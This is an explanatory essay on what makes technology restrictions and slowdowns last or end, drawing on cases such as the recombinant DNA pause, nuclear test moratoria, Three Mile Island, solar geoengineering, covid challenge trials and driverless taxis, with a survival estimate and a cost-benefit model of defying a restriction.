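# What determines whether a technology slowdown persists or fades

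## What a technology slowdown is, and the ways one can end

A technology slowdown is a period in which people research, build or use a technology less than they otherwise would have. Accidents, bans, funding cuts and public alarm have all caused slowdowns, and their lengths vary widely. In July 1974 a committee of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined together from different sources. Most of those experiments could go ahead seven months later, and within about two years of the request the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had published safety guidelines for them. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, to protect people on the ground from sonic booms, and that ban is still in force in October 2026.

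Neither group set out to stop its technology for good. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the ban with a limit on the boom itself, says the agency thought in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonic without a boom reaching the ground. The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment on the proposal, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The two decisions were made a year apart and both sounded provisional, but they led to delays of months in one case and half a century in the other.

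### Restrictions, moratoria, bans and stalls

A slowdown is what happens to an activity, while a restriction is the rule, agreement, funding limit or norm that causes or sustains the slowdown. A restriction can work with very little law behind it. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) reviewed twelve suspensions in diplomacy and science, including one on nuclear tests. The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions in 1996, but the treaty needs ratification by all 44 states with nuclear technology and had not entered into force when they wrote. Nearly all the nuclear-armed states were still keeping a promise not to test.

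A moratorium is a suspension meant to last until a set date or until some condition is met, while a ban stays in place until someone repeals it. The finding, safeguard or date that should end a restriction is its exit condition, and some exit conditions are much easier to check than others. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to a sixty-day moratorium, so anyone could check when it was due to end. In late 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* reports that they would lift it only if there were a scientific and political consensus, but it is hard to say what would count as one.

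Moratoria and bans are clearly distinct on paper, but much less so in practice. Since the mid-1990s the US Congress has forbidden federal funding of research that destroys human embryos. The prohibition formally lasts for one budget at a time, because it is an amendment to the health department's annual spending bill, but Congress had renewed it every year for two decades when Herzog and Parson wrote. An expiry date is therefore weak evidence that a restriction will expire. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018), in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, complain that policymakers in this field turn to bans and pauses too readily and neglect the alternative of time-limited oversight.

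A stall is a slowdown that continues because money, skilled people or customers are missing, not because a restriction holds it in place. The United States stopped dumping radioactive waste at sea in 1970 because it decided that dumping was not the cheapest way to dispose of it, thirteen years before other countries agreed to suspend the practice. A restriction can also obscure a stall. Congress cut off funding for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the FAA's ban, as Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* recounts. Repealing the ban would not by itself get a supersonic airliner built.

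### What the restriction covers

A limit on deployment keeps a finished product out of use but allows research to continue, which a limit on research does not. This affects how long a restriction lasts, because the conditions for lifting it usually can't be met without research. Herzog and Parson's design rule for moratoria based on risk is that the suspension must cover the dangerous activity without blocking work to measure or control the danger.

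Limits on adoption come later still, when a product has been approved but people cannot or will not use it. The European Union's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops shows limits on both approval and adoption. In June 1999 twelve member states, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, traceability and labelling. Approvals resumed in April 2004, but a decade later nine member states still kept their farmers from growing GM crops. Measured by approvals alone, the European slowdown ended in 2004, but it continued for seed companies trying to sell to farmers in those nine countries.

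The EU's official position was that no suspension had taken place during those five years, and that its governments had simply been careful in the normal course of assessment. A moratorium that no one has formally declared is de facto, and it can even come about by neglect. In 1975 the US health department lifted a short moratorium on funding embryo research, with new regulations that required an ethics board to review each proposal. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and no one renewed them. Without a board to review proposals, the research could not receive federal money, and in 1985 Congress turned this accidental ban into a legal prohibition. De facto restrictions are easy to overlook, and they can be awkward to end because there may be no recorded decision to reverse.

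### Lost speed and lost position

A restriction can end without the field recovering the progress it lost. Suppose a field normally advances at a rate *r* per year, and a restriction cuts this to *s* for *T* years. When the restriction ends, the field is behind where it would have been by (*r* − *s*) × *T*, or (1 − *s*/*r*) × *T* years of normal progress. For example, a five-year restriction leaves the field five years behind if it stops progress completely, and two and a half years behind if it halves the rate.

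If the field then returns to its old rate *r*, it stays that far behind permanently. It catches up only if it progresses faster than *r* for a while, which may happen if people spent the pause planning or can use what others learned in the meantime. If the pause drove people away, the field resumes at a slower rate than before and the gap keeps growing. Herzog and Parson describe American stem-cell researchers who had to choose between dropping promising work, moving somewhere with fewer funding restrictions, and continuing in legal uncertainty. President Obama widened federal funding in 2009, but that could not restore the time already lost.

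Some delays leave no such gap. In 2000 the United States and Mexico agreed to a ten-year ban on oil drilling in a strip along their new sea boundary in the Gulf of Mexico, and they later extended it to 2014. Herzog and Parson judge that the United States lost nothing in the long run, since the oil was still there. A research field is harder to restart once its teams have scattered, so how long a restriction will last and how far it will set the technology back are separate questions.

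### Five endings

A slowdown can persist, fade if the activity returns, or harden if a temporary restriction becomes a lasting ban. The outcome depends on which of five things happens to the restriction.

A slowdown ends most neatly when its planned exit condition is met and the people in charge lift the restriction. The pause on recombinant DNA research ended this way. In a letter published on 26 July 1974 (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*), scientists asked for a pause until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. A conference met for this purpose at Asilomar, California, on 24–26 February 1975 (Berg and Singer, 1995, *The recombinant DNA controversy*). It matched experiments to safety measures, and most of the work resumed despite strong objections from a minority.

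Somebody has to judge whether the condition holds, though, and outsiders may not accept the judgement. In 2012, influenza researchers paused experiments that made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread between mammals. When they declared their own pause over in early 2013, a risk assessment that NIH had called for was unfinished and most countries had no specific rules for such work. In October 2014, after a string of safety lapses at US federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped federal funding for a wider class of gain-of-function studies, which give a virus new abilities.

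Evasion weakens other restrictions while they stay officially in place. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial limits to zero from 1986. The treaty let members opt out by objecting within ninety days and allowed whaling for research. Norway objected, and resumed whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection, then killed thousands of whales under the research exception. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation whose legality other members dispute. Catches still stayed far below their level before the moratorium, so the restriction is better described as eroded than ended.

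Rivalry can override a restriction. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped nuclear testing in 1958, when talks on a test ban began. The talks stalled as tension between Washington and Moscow rose and France carried out its first test, and all three moratoria ended in 1961. Herzog and Parson think the pause still helped the three countries agree in 1963 on a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

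The second pause in nuclear testing, which began in 1991, has gone differently, and a substitute may be part of the reason. Nuclear states developed ways to check that their weapons still work without detonating them, known as stockpile stewardship. Herzog and Parson cautiously suggest that this has reduced the states' interest in testing. When a substitute is good enough, the restriction hardly matters, and the slowdown persists mostly because few people still want to do what was restricted. But their interest can return. The US government said in 2007 that it would test again if necessary to fix a problem in a warhead critical to its deterrent.

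The last way a slowdown can end is in a ban. In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste pending an expert assessment, which came two years later. The assessment was inconclusive about the low-level waste in dispute, so the parties extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed a new panel. After six years of work, the panel found no evidence of significant harm. By then most governments had turned against dumping for other reasons, and in 1993 they banned it. The Soviet Union had kept dumping throughout, so the moratorium was evaded in the same decade that it hardened into a ban. The case is awkward for forecasters because the moratorium was tied to a scientific finding, yet the restriction got stricter even though the finding was fairly reassuring.

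### Twelve cases

All the cases in the table except the supersonic ban come from Herzog and Parson, so "running in 2016" means the restriction was in force when they wrote.

| Activity | Start | End | Who imposed the restriction | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | February 1975, except for two types | A committee of scientists | Worldwide and voluntary; all researchers complied |
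| Nuclear tests, first pause | 1958 | 1961 | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain | Those three only |
| Nuclear tests, second pause | 1991 | Running in 2016 | The Soviet Union first, then France, the US and others | Nearly all nuclear-armed states; North Korea had no moratorium |
| Mining in Antarctica | 1976, then a fifty-year term from a 1991 agreement | Running in 2016 | The Antarctic Treaty parties | Those parties |
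| Dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea | 1983 | 1993, when it hardened into a ban | The London Convention parties | Voluntary; the Soviet Union ignored it |
| Commercial whaling | 1986, after a vote in 1982 | Running in 2016 | International Whaling Commission | Members, apart from those that objected or used exceptions |
| Embryo research in the US | 1974, 1980 and the mid-1990s | 1975, 1993; the third was running in 2016 | Health department and Congress | Federal money only |
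| Human reproductive cloning in the US | 1997 | No single end; several states have since banned it | President Clinton, the biotechnology industry and scientific societies | Federal money by order, private laboratories by choice |
| H5N1 transmission experiments | January 2012 | Early 2013 | 39 influenza researchers | Voluntary |
| Gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS | October 2014 | Running in 2016 | Obama administration | Federal money; about two dozen experiments |
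| New GM crop approvals in the EU | June 1999 | April 2004 | Twelve member states | The whole EU, de facto |
| Civil supersonic flight over the US | 1973 | Still running in October 2026 | FAA | US territory, with special authorisations for test flights |

Four of the twelve restrictions ended within about five years and let the activity resume: those on recombinant DNA, the first nuclear pause, the H5N1 experiments and EU crop approvals. Only nuclear testing resumed without new limits. Two types of recombinant DNA experiment remained off limits, and the influenza researchers restarted only in countries that had approved guidelines. The restrictions that lasted longer tend to still be in force, with exceptions. Congress released money for embryo research in 1993, after thirteen years, but soon cut it off again, and the Gulf drilling pause ended after fourteen. Twelve cases are a weak basis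 for a general rule, and eleven of them come from one study, which left out proposals that nobody adopted and suspensions that drew little debate. Still, the pattern is suggestive enough to raise the question of what the short restrictions had in common.

These are the questions to put to a case, in roughly the order in which to ask them:

1. Did the restriction cause the slowdown, or had the money and the customers already gone?
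2. How much value does each year of waiting cost, and who would have kept it as profit or power?
3. Can people get the same benefit another way, or carry on where the restriction does not reach?
4. How many countries and firms have to comply, and could one of them go ahead alone?
5. Does a government want the technology for its own security?
6. Do opponents fear a risk that evidence could shrink, or do they think the activity wrong in itself?
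7. Does anyone have the job, or a good reason, to remove the rule when the danger looks smaller?
8. Are the opponents organised, and are the people who would benefit too scattered to push back?
9. If a disaster set off the slowdown, how long will the public stay alarmed?
10. Do the skills and suppliers still exist, and if not, who would pay to rebuild them?

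## Finding the real cause of a slowdown and allowing for missing cases

A past slowdown is evidence about the effects of restrictions only if a restriction caused it. People tend to blame the event they remember best. Orders for US nuclear reactors collapsed four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the accident is easy to blame for the slowdown. It was arguably the country's worst reactor accident, and no US utility ordered a reactor that year or in the twenty-four years after it.

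### Dating the downturn

The orders and cancellations below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook of US government statistics. The last column shows the lowest and highest forecasts that regional utility councils made that year for growth in peak electricity demand. Those forecasts come from the same agency's study of abandoned reactors, *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

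| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Forecast demand growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 7.6–10.3 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 7.3–10.8 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 7.7–9.9 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 6.3–10.0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 5.5–8.7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 4.6–8.3 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 4.9–7.3 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 3.2–6.3 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 3.3–6.0 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 1.9–5.6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 1.5–4.4 |
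| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 1.8–4.2 |

In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities ordered thirteen reactors and cancelled thirty-seven. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

Slower growth in demand is an obvious possible cause of the slowdown. Electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year since 1960, and utilities planned for that to continue. According to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of…* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut that growth to around 3 percent. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak times, but they had 27 percent more in 1974 and 35 percent more in 1975.

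Utilities also ran short of money at the same time. In the second half of 1974 they put off about half of their nuclear projects, blaming worsening finances and lower demand forecasts, according to an official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Interest rates explain less of the collapse in orders than they first appear to. Koomey and Hultman point out that US rates peaked near 20 percent around 1980, but that was five years too late to explain the collapse. The yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 percent in 1965 to 9.2 percent in 1970, yet orders tripled over the next three years. By 1975 the yield was 10.3 percent. Expensive borrowing probably hurt because demand and utility earnings were weakening too.

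The Energy Information Administration also collected the reasons for the 100 cancellations through 1982, from the utilities or from regulators' written decisions. The reasons included lower demand forecasts for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, regulation for 38 and cheaper alternatives for 18. Most cancellations had more than one reason, and regulation was never the only one. The mix stayed much the same, except that cheaper alternatives were cited more often in later years. Regulation did not become a more common reason after 1979, as it should have if the accident had changed why utilities gave up on reactors. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office on power plants of all kinds, also listed slower demand growth first among five causes, with doubts about nuclear power fourth.

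The Three Mile Island accident did not necessarily cause every reactor cancellation that came after it. Virginia Electric & Power dropped two reactors in 1977 after demand fell, and a third in 1980. Power Magazine places the third "in the wake of Three Mile Island", but the company's stated reasons included lower forecast demand.

The accident did make things worse. The federal regulator issued no operating licences for ten months, then required approved evacuation plans before it would license a plant. New safety rules delayed reactors already under construction and raised their cost, though by how much is disputed. The industry also lost credibility, because it had told the public that such an accident couldn't happen. The 40 percent figure probably understates the damage after 1979, because it counts all cancellations equally. Construction had begun on eighteen of the forty reactors cancelled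 from 1980 to 1982, but on none of those cancelled before 1980.

The original slump began before the accident, so the accident didn't cause it, but it may have helped prolong it. Orders had dipped before, to nine in 1969, and then recovered. Koomey and Hultman are convinced that the other causes together did more than the accident to prevent new orders after 1979, though they concede that nobody will ever know exactly how much each contributed.

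Dating a downturn also requires the right data. For US nuclear power, reactor orders are a better guide than the number of licensed reactors, because orders show when utilities changed their minds. The number of licensed reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered long before. Anyone who looked only at working reactors would place the downturn in the 1990s and look for its cause in that decade.

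### Whether the technology would have succeeded anyway

Even a restriction that came before the slowdown may have made no difference. One test is to look at places that escaped the supposed cause. Koomey and Hultman note that France, Germany and Britain also had rising reactor costs and long delays without an accident like Three Mile Island. Another test is to look at rival technologies in the same market. American utilities cancelled 39 coal, oil and gas units between 1972 and 1982, whose total capacity was about a fifth of that of the cancelled reactors. Weak demand therefore hurt fossil-fuel plants too, but it hurt nuclear plants most because they took longer to build and needed more capital.

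In California, a restriction clearly did matter. A 1976 law barred new nuclear sites until, among other conditions, the federal government had settled how to dispose of the waste. The law led utilities to cancel two planned reactors and contributed to the loss of two more. All four belong in a study of restrictions, but most of the other 96 reactors on the list do not.

Some long-lasting restrictions appear to hold only because few people want what they forbid. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks this is why bans on human reproductive cloning have worked. The 1977 treaty prohibiting military weather control has also faced little pressure, because the cloud seeding that the United States tried in Vietnam was unreliable and nobody has made the technology work since.

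In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that policy can probably change when technologies arrive, in what order and in what form, but he suspects that the major ones arrive eventually. If he is right, a restriction can delay a technology by decades without preventing it for good, so it is more useful to estimate the length of the delay than to ask only whether the technology would have succeeded anyway.

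### Cases that never reach the list

Reading each case carefully doesn't help if the list of cases is lopsided. The most common mistake is to collect only technologies that stalled and look for what they have in common. If eight out of ten stalled technologies had suffered a serious accident, that would be little evidence that accidents cause stalls if eight out of ten technologies that kept growing had suffered one too. The political scientist Barbara Geddes made this point in 1990 about research on economic growth. Scholars had looked at fast-growing economies, noticed that several of them repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When she added slower-growing countries, the pattern largely disappeared.

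AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on cases where someone had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back or hesitated. Choosing cases by their outcome in this way is sensible for learning how restraint works, but it cannot show how often people with the same incentives went ahead.

Other cases are missing because nobody recorded them. A laboratory that stops an experiment for a month and then resumes may leave no public trace, which makes slowdowns look longer than they typically are. Ideas that people considered and dropped can also easily go unrecorded, which makes lasting restraint look rarer than it is. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

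A list of restrictions in force today has a different flaw, which is that it overrepresents long ones. If one three-month pause and one fifty-year ban began every year, half of all restrictions would be short, but on any given day about fifty bans and at most one pause would be in force. Someone who surveyed only current restrictions would conclude that nearly all restrictions last for decades. Surveying only finished ones would lead to underestimating how long restrictions last, because the longest are the least likely to have finished.

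### A survival estimate for the twelve cases

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that each of those patients survived at least until the trial ended. The Kaplan–Meier method uses this partial information. Whenever one or more cases end, it multiplies the running estimate of survival by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases still being followed just before that time and *d* is the number that end. A case whose ending nobody has seen counts in *n* until its last observation.

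For the twelve cases tabulated earlier, a restriction ends when it is lifted and the activity can resume. American embryo research had three restrictions, which brings the number of restrictions to fourteen. Most of those still in force are followed only until 2016, when Herzog and Parson wrote. The moratorium on dumping radioactive waste was replaced by a ban after ten years, so dumping could not resume, and the case is followed for ten years with no ending recorded. Cloning had no single end date and counts as restricted until 2016.

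| Years after start | What happened | *n* | *d* | Multiply by | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Recombinant DNA pause ended | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 92.9% |
| 1 | First embryo moratorium and H5N1 pause ended | 13 | 2 | 11/13 | 78.6% |
| 2 | Gain-of-function pause last observed | 11 | 0 | 1 | 78.6% |
| 3 | First nuclear test pause ended | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 70.7% |
| 4.8 | EU resumed GM crop approvals | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 62.9% |
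| 10 | Dumping moratorium became a ban | 8 | 0 | 1 | 62.9% |
| 13 | Second embryo restriction ended | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 53.9% |
| 19 to 53 | Six restrictions last observed, all running | 6 | 0 | 1 | 53.9% |

The last six are cloning at 19 years, the third embryo restriction at about 20, the second nuclear test pause at 25, whaling at 30, Antarctic mining at 40 and supersonic flight at 53. An estimated 54 percent of restrictions last longer than 13 years. The estimated share never falls below half, so the median length can't be estimated from these cases.

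This estimate is not a reliable forecast, partly because it rests on only fourteen restrictions. To calculate its standard error, we first add up *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)) for each row with an ending, which gives 1/182 + 2/143 + 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/42, or 0.068. Multiplying the square root of that sum, 0.26, by the estimate of 0.539 gives a standard error of 0.14. The 95 percent range therefore runs from about 26 to 81 percent, and even this assumes that the restrictions are independent and a random sample. They are not independent, because three concern embryo research and two concern nuclear tests, and the sample is not random, because it includes only restrictions prominent enough for someone to write about.

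The result also depends on what counts as an ending. Counting the dumping moratorium as over when it became a ban lowers the final figure from 54 to 47 percent and makes the median thirteen years. If five three-month pauses left no record, adding them back multiplies every figure after three months by 14/19, which lowers the final one from 54 to 40 percent. The method also assumes that a case that drops out would have had the same chance of ending as those that remain, which is hard to believe of a moratorium that had just become a ban.

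Five of the six endings came within five years. This could mean that restrictions grow stronger with age, or that some were always going to be short and others long. If a hundred sixty-day pauses and a hundred permanent bans began on the same day, only the bans would remain after a year, although none of them would have become stronger. Anyone predicting how long a particular restriction will last has to work out which kind it is, because an average over both kinds can't show this.

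### Kelly and Maas on whether restraint lasts

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly searched the last thousand years for bans on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group, and found about 40. He concludes that bans are rare, hard to enforce, and seldom outlast the technology's normal life. He sees them as postponements that have become shorter as technology has sped up.

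The chart behind his last claim includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began twenty years before he drew it could appear only if it had lasted less than twenty years, whereas a medieval ban could appear at almost any length. Recent bans would therefore look shorter on the chart even if bans were lasting as long as ever. This effect can be large. Of the fourteen restrictions above, the six that ended had a median length of two years, but the median for all fourteen can't be calculated because more than half have not ended.

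The lengths of old bans are also uncertain. Kelly says Japan outlawed guns for a century, while Matthijs Maas (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, gives 250 years. Kelly also says Ming China had no exploration ships for three centuries, but Sandberg considers the content, length and effect of the Chinese sea bans highly debatable.

Maas, a legal scholar who wrote with AI in mind, thinks that restraint is more common than people realise, because they remember failures of arms control better than weapons that nobody built. His examples of restraint include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. He argues that when a state gives up a technology because of its risks, later observers often assume that it could never have worked. In an online comment,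 he said that his longlist had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more investigation.

Some apparent cases of restraint may have other causes. Electric cars once matched petrol cars in US market share, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Maas's essay, found this very implausible and suggested that the batteries weren't good enough. The energy batteries store for their weight has risen about fivefold since 1990 alone. Others combine the two explanations by arguing that electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand-cranking. Gietelink Oldenziel dismissed that chain of causes as too long and too weak to matter much. He hadn't studied the case closely, but the battery explanation is simpler and seems more likely. If it is right, early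 electric cars failed commercially without anyone holding them back.

Kelly and Maas disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things. Kelly counts official bans, while Maas also includes projects that ended because of cost, infighting or a change of mind. Formal bans could usually fail even if people often abandoned technologies without being forced to. Maas is probably right that the record misses many abandoned projects, but nobody knows how many, and he doesn't count the technologies that people did build. Until someone sorts his 160 candidates by cause, the list is better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is common.

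## How much value is lost by waiting, and who would have earned it

Anyone judging how long a restriction will last has to separate a technology's total value from its capturable value, the part that its builder can keep as profit or power. On some estimates, governments and scientists have left technologies worth trillions of dollars unused. Most of that value would have gone to people other than those who had to take the risk of going ahead, and a company has little reason to take risks for benefits it can't charge for. So it is wrong to claim, as people who doubt that restraint can last often do, that somebody will build any technology that is valuable enough, whatever the rules say.

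### When it pays to go ahead

Suppose a restriction will delay a technology by *T* years. A firm that ignores it would keep a profit of *G* a year during that time, after its own costs, but has a probability *p* of a punishment that costs it *C*. The punishment can include fines, lost licences and lost customers. Going ahead pays when

*G* × *T* > *p* × *C*

This inequality does not include the total benefit to society. In the example below, a technology is worth $100 billion a year to the world, the delay is two years, and a firm that goes ahead has a 50 percent chance of losing $10 billion. The two columns differ only in how much of the benefit the firm can keep.

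| | Low capturable value | High capturable value |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit a year | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Share the firm keeps | 0.1% | 10% |
| Profit over the two-year delay | $0.2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected punishment | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| What the firm does | Waits | Goes ahead |
| Delay at which both sides are equal | 50 years | 6 months |

The last row matters most for predicting how long a restriction will last. A firm with little to gain can wait for decades, but one with a lot to gain may lose patience after a few months. It could then break the rule, or pay lawyers and lobbyists to get the restriction lifted. The profit it is missing sets a rough limit on what it would pay them.

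The inequality does not account for conscience, and it assumes the firm keeps its profits until the delay ends. If regulators can shut a project down on its first day, *G* is close to zero no matter how valuable the technology is.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering by stratospheric aerosol injection means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests might cost another $100 billion a year or less.

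The benefit is therefore at least a hundred times the direct cost. Heninger then asked what each possible actor would gain.

| Who might act | What it stands to gain | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| A broad group of countries | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | Governments would have to agree on something controversial |
| One large country | About $10 billion a year, net | Too little research to know that the risks are small |
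| A coastal city | Flood losses avoided, in some cities worth more than geoengineering would cost | Levees and dikes cost about the same or less |
| A large oil company | Protection for a business that earns $10–25 billion a year | A backlash could cost it important markets |

Heninger estimated that a large country's net gain is between a thousandth and a hundredth of the world's gain, based on what some large countries already spend on climate policy and what they think they get in return. He also judged the oil companies by their spending. Some have spent tens of millions of dollars a year on climate denial, which would not be enough to pay for geoengineering. The few billion a year that some have put into green investments might be enough.

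The trillion-dollar estimate depends on the particles working roughly as models predict, on side effects being much less harmful than warming, and on how much harm warming does. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal consequences for human societies. Even if Heninger is right about mid-century, most of the loss from waiting has yet to occur, so it is not very surprising that nobody has deployed the technology.

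Until 2006 scientists observed a taboo on publishing about geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 the annual number was above fifty. Outdoor work has not grown nearly as fast. Heninger counted two attempts since 2010 to test aerosol injection in the stratosphere, neither of which went ahead. He blames environmental groups, which campaigned against the tests, and most climate scientists, whose opposition makes funding scarce. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports only modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments for geoengineering of all kinds.

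Companies could earn little from the technology, which probably helped its opponents. An experiment earns even less than deployment would, so no company had much reason to fight for one. The startup Make Sunsets still released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022 without waiting for scientists to agree, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. But a few balloons are tiny in scale compared with a programme costing at least a billion dollars a year.

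Capturable value doesn't fully explain why large countries hold back, because Heninger's example would still have a net gain of $10 billion a year. He thinks the main reason is that nobody has done the experiments. A gain of that size is also small for a large government, and a dispute with its neighbours over the weather could easily cost more.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary late-stage trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease naturally. Challenge trials are legal, and ethics boards have approved dozens of them for diseases such as malaria, cholera and influenza. During the covid pandemic, the campaign group 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who wanted to volunteer, but the first covid challenge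 trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

The ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began in July 2020 and took four months. A challenge trial could have taken two, so Heninger (2023), in a study for AI Impacts, estimates that it would have saved two months. To estimate the losses over those two months, he spread the Institute for Progress's estimate of U.S. losses from the pandemic, $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million deaths, evenly over 25 months. Two months' share is $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 deaths. He multiplied the money by four and the deaths by six to cover the whole world, which gives roughly $3–7 trillion and 540,000–660,000 deaths.

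A second method gives far fewer deaths. About 540,000 Americans died of covid in the first year of the pandemic and 430,000 in the second, when vaccines were available. That is about 10,000 fewer a month, or 20,000 over two months. Heninger thinks both estimates are too low, the first because vaccines became widely available just after the worst of the pandemic, and the second because new variants and weaker precautions raised deaths in the second year.

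The two-month estimate is less certain than it looks. Before a challenge trial can start, researchers must grow the virus to a medical standard, find a safe dose and get approval. Heninger says this preparation typically takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight, yet he assumes it could have been finished by July 2020. Eight months of preparation starting in March 2020, when the scale of the crisis became clear, would have lasted until November, when the ordinary trials were finishing. To save any time, researchers would have had to start before the pandemic or prepare in less than eight months.

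He also considers skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to people who were ill. Results might then have come in May 2020, six months earlier than they did. He calls this very speculative, because he found no detailed plan for it, factories might not have kept up, and a rushed vaccine might have put people off.

### Who would have kept the gains

The AI Impacts researchers disagree about whether the vaccine makers had much to gain from selling earlier. Heninger notes that Pfizer and Moderna each took in tens of billions of dollars from their covid vaccines, at profit margins of 25 to 60 percent, and thinks that selling two months earlier would probably have earned either company billions more. Rick Korzekwa, who drew the lessons from the case studies, isn't sure the companies could have captured that gain, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

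Both could be right, depending on whether one company or both finished early. If only one had finished two months sooner, it could have taken orders from the other. If both had, they might have sold much the same doses to the same governments, only earlier. Even on Heninger's view, the potential earnings were billions of dollars, or around a tenth of one percent of the trillions lost worldwide.

A company can't appeal an ethics board's refusal, and the board gets little credit if a trial succeeds. Korzekwa suspects that if Pfizer had infected volunteers against the rules, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might have ceased to exist. With *p* near one and *C* near the value of the whole company, a few billion dollars of extra profit was far too little to justify breaking the rules.

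Korzekwa says the biggest reason to doubt that the case studies show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty over who could capture the value. He can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The same uncertainty applies to the third case, nuclear power, because much of its benefit would have been better public health. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists eleven plausible cases that the organization had not investigated, including airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

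Governments can value benefits that no company could sell. The US government ordered hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before it knew whether they worked, which probably brought widespread vaccination forward by months. Yet Heninger also reports that Pfizer and the Food and Drug Administration resisted political pressure to approve a vaccine before the 2020 election. This is better evidence of real restraint than the lack of challenge trials, because the politicians applying the pressure expected to benefit from early approval.

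### Driverless taxis

Passengers pay for each driverless taxi ride, so the operator collects part of the value directly. Two serious accidents have tested whether alarm could stop a technology with this much demand.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests, restarted on a small scale in December 2018, and agreed two years later to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carried on and launched a paid ride service around Phoenix in December 2018.

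The second accident was in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi then dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition, so the accident was not the only reason Cruise closed.

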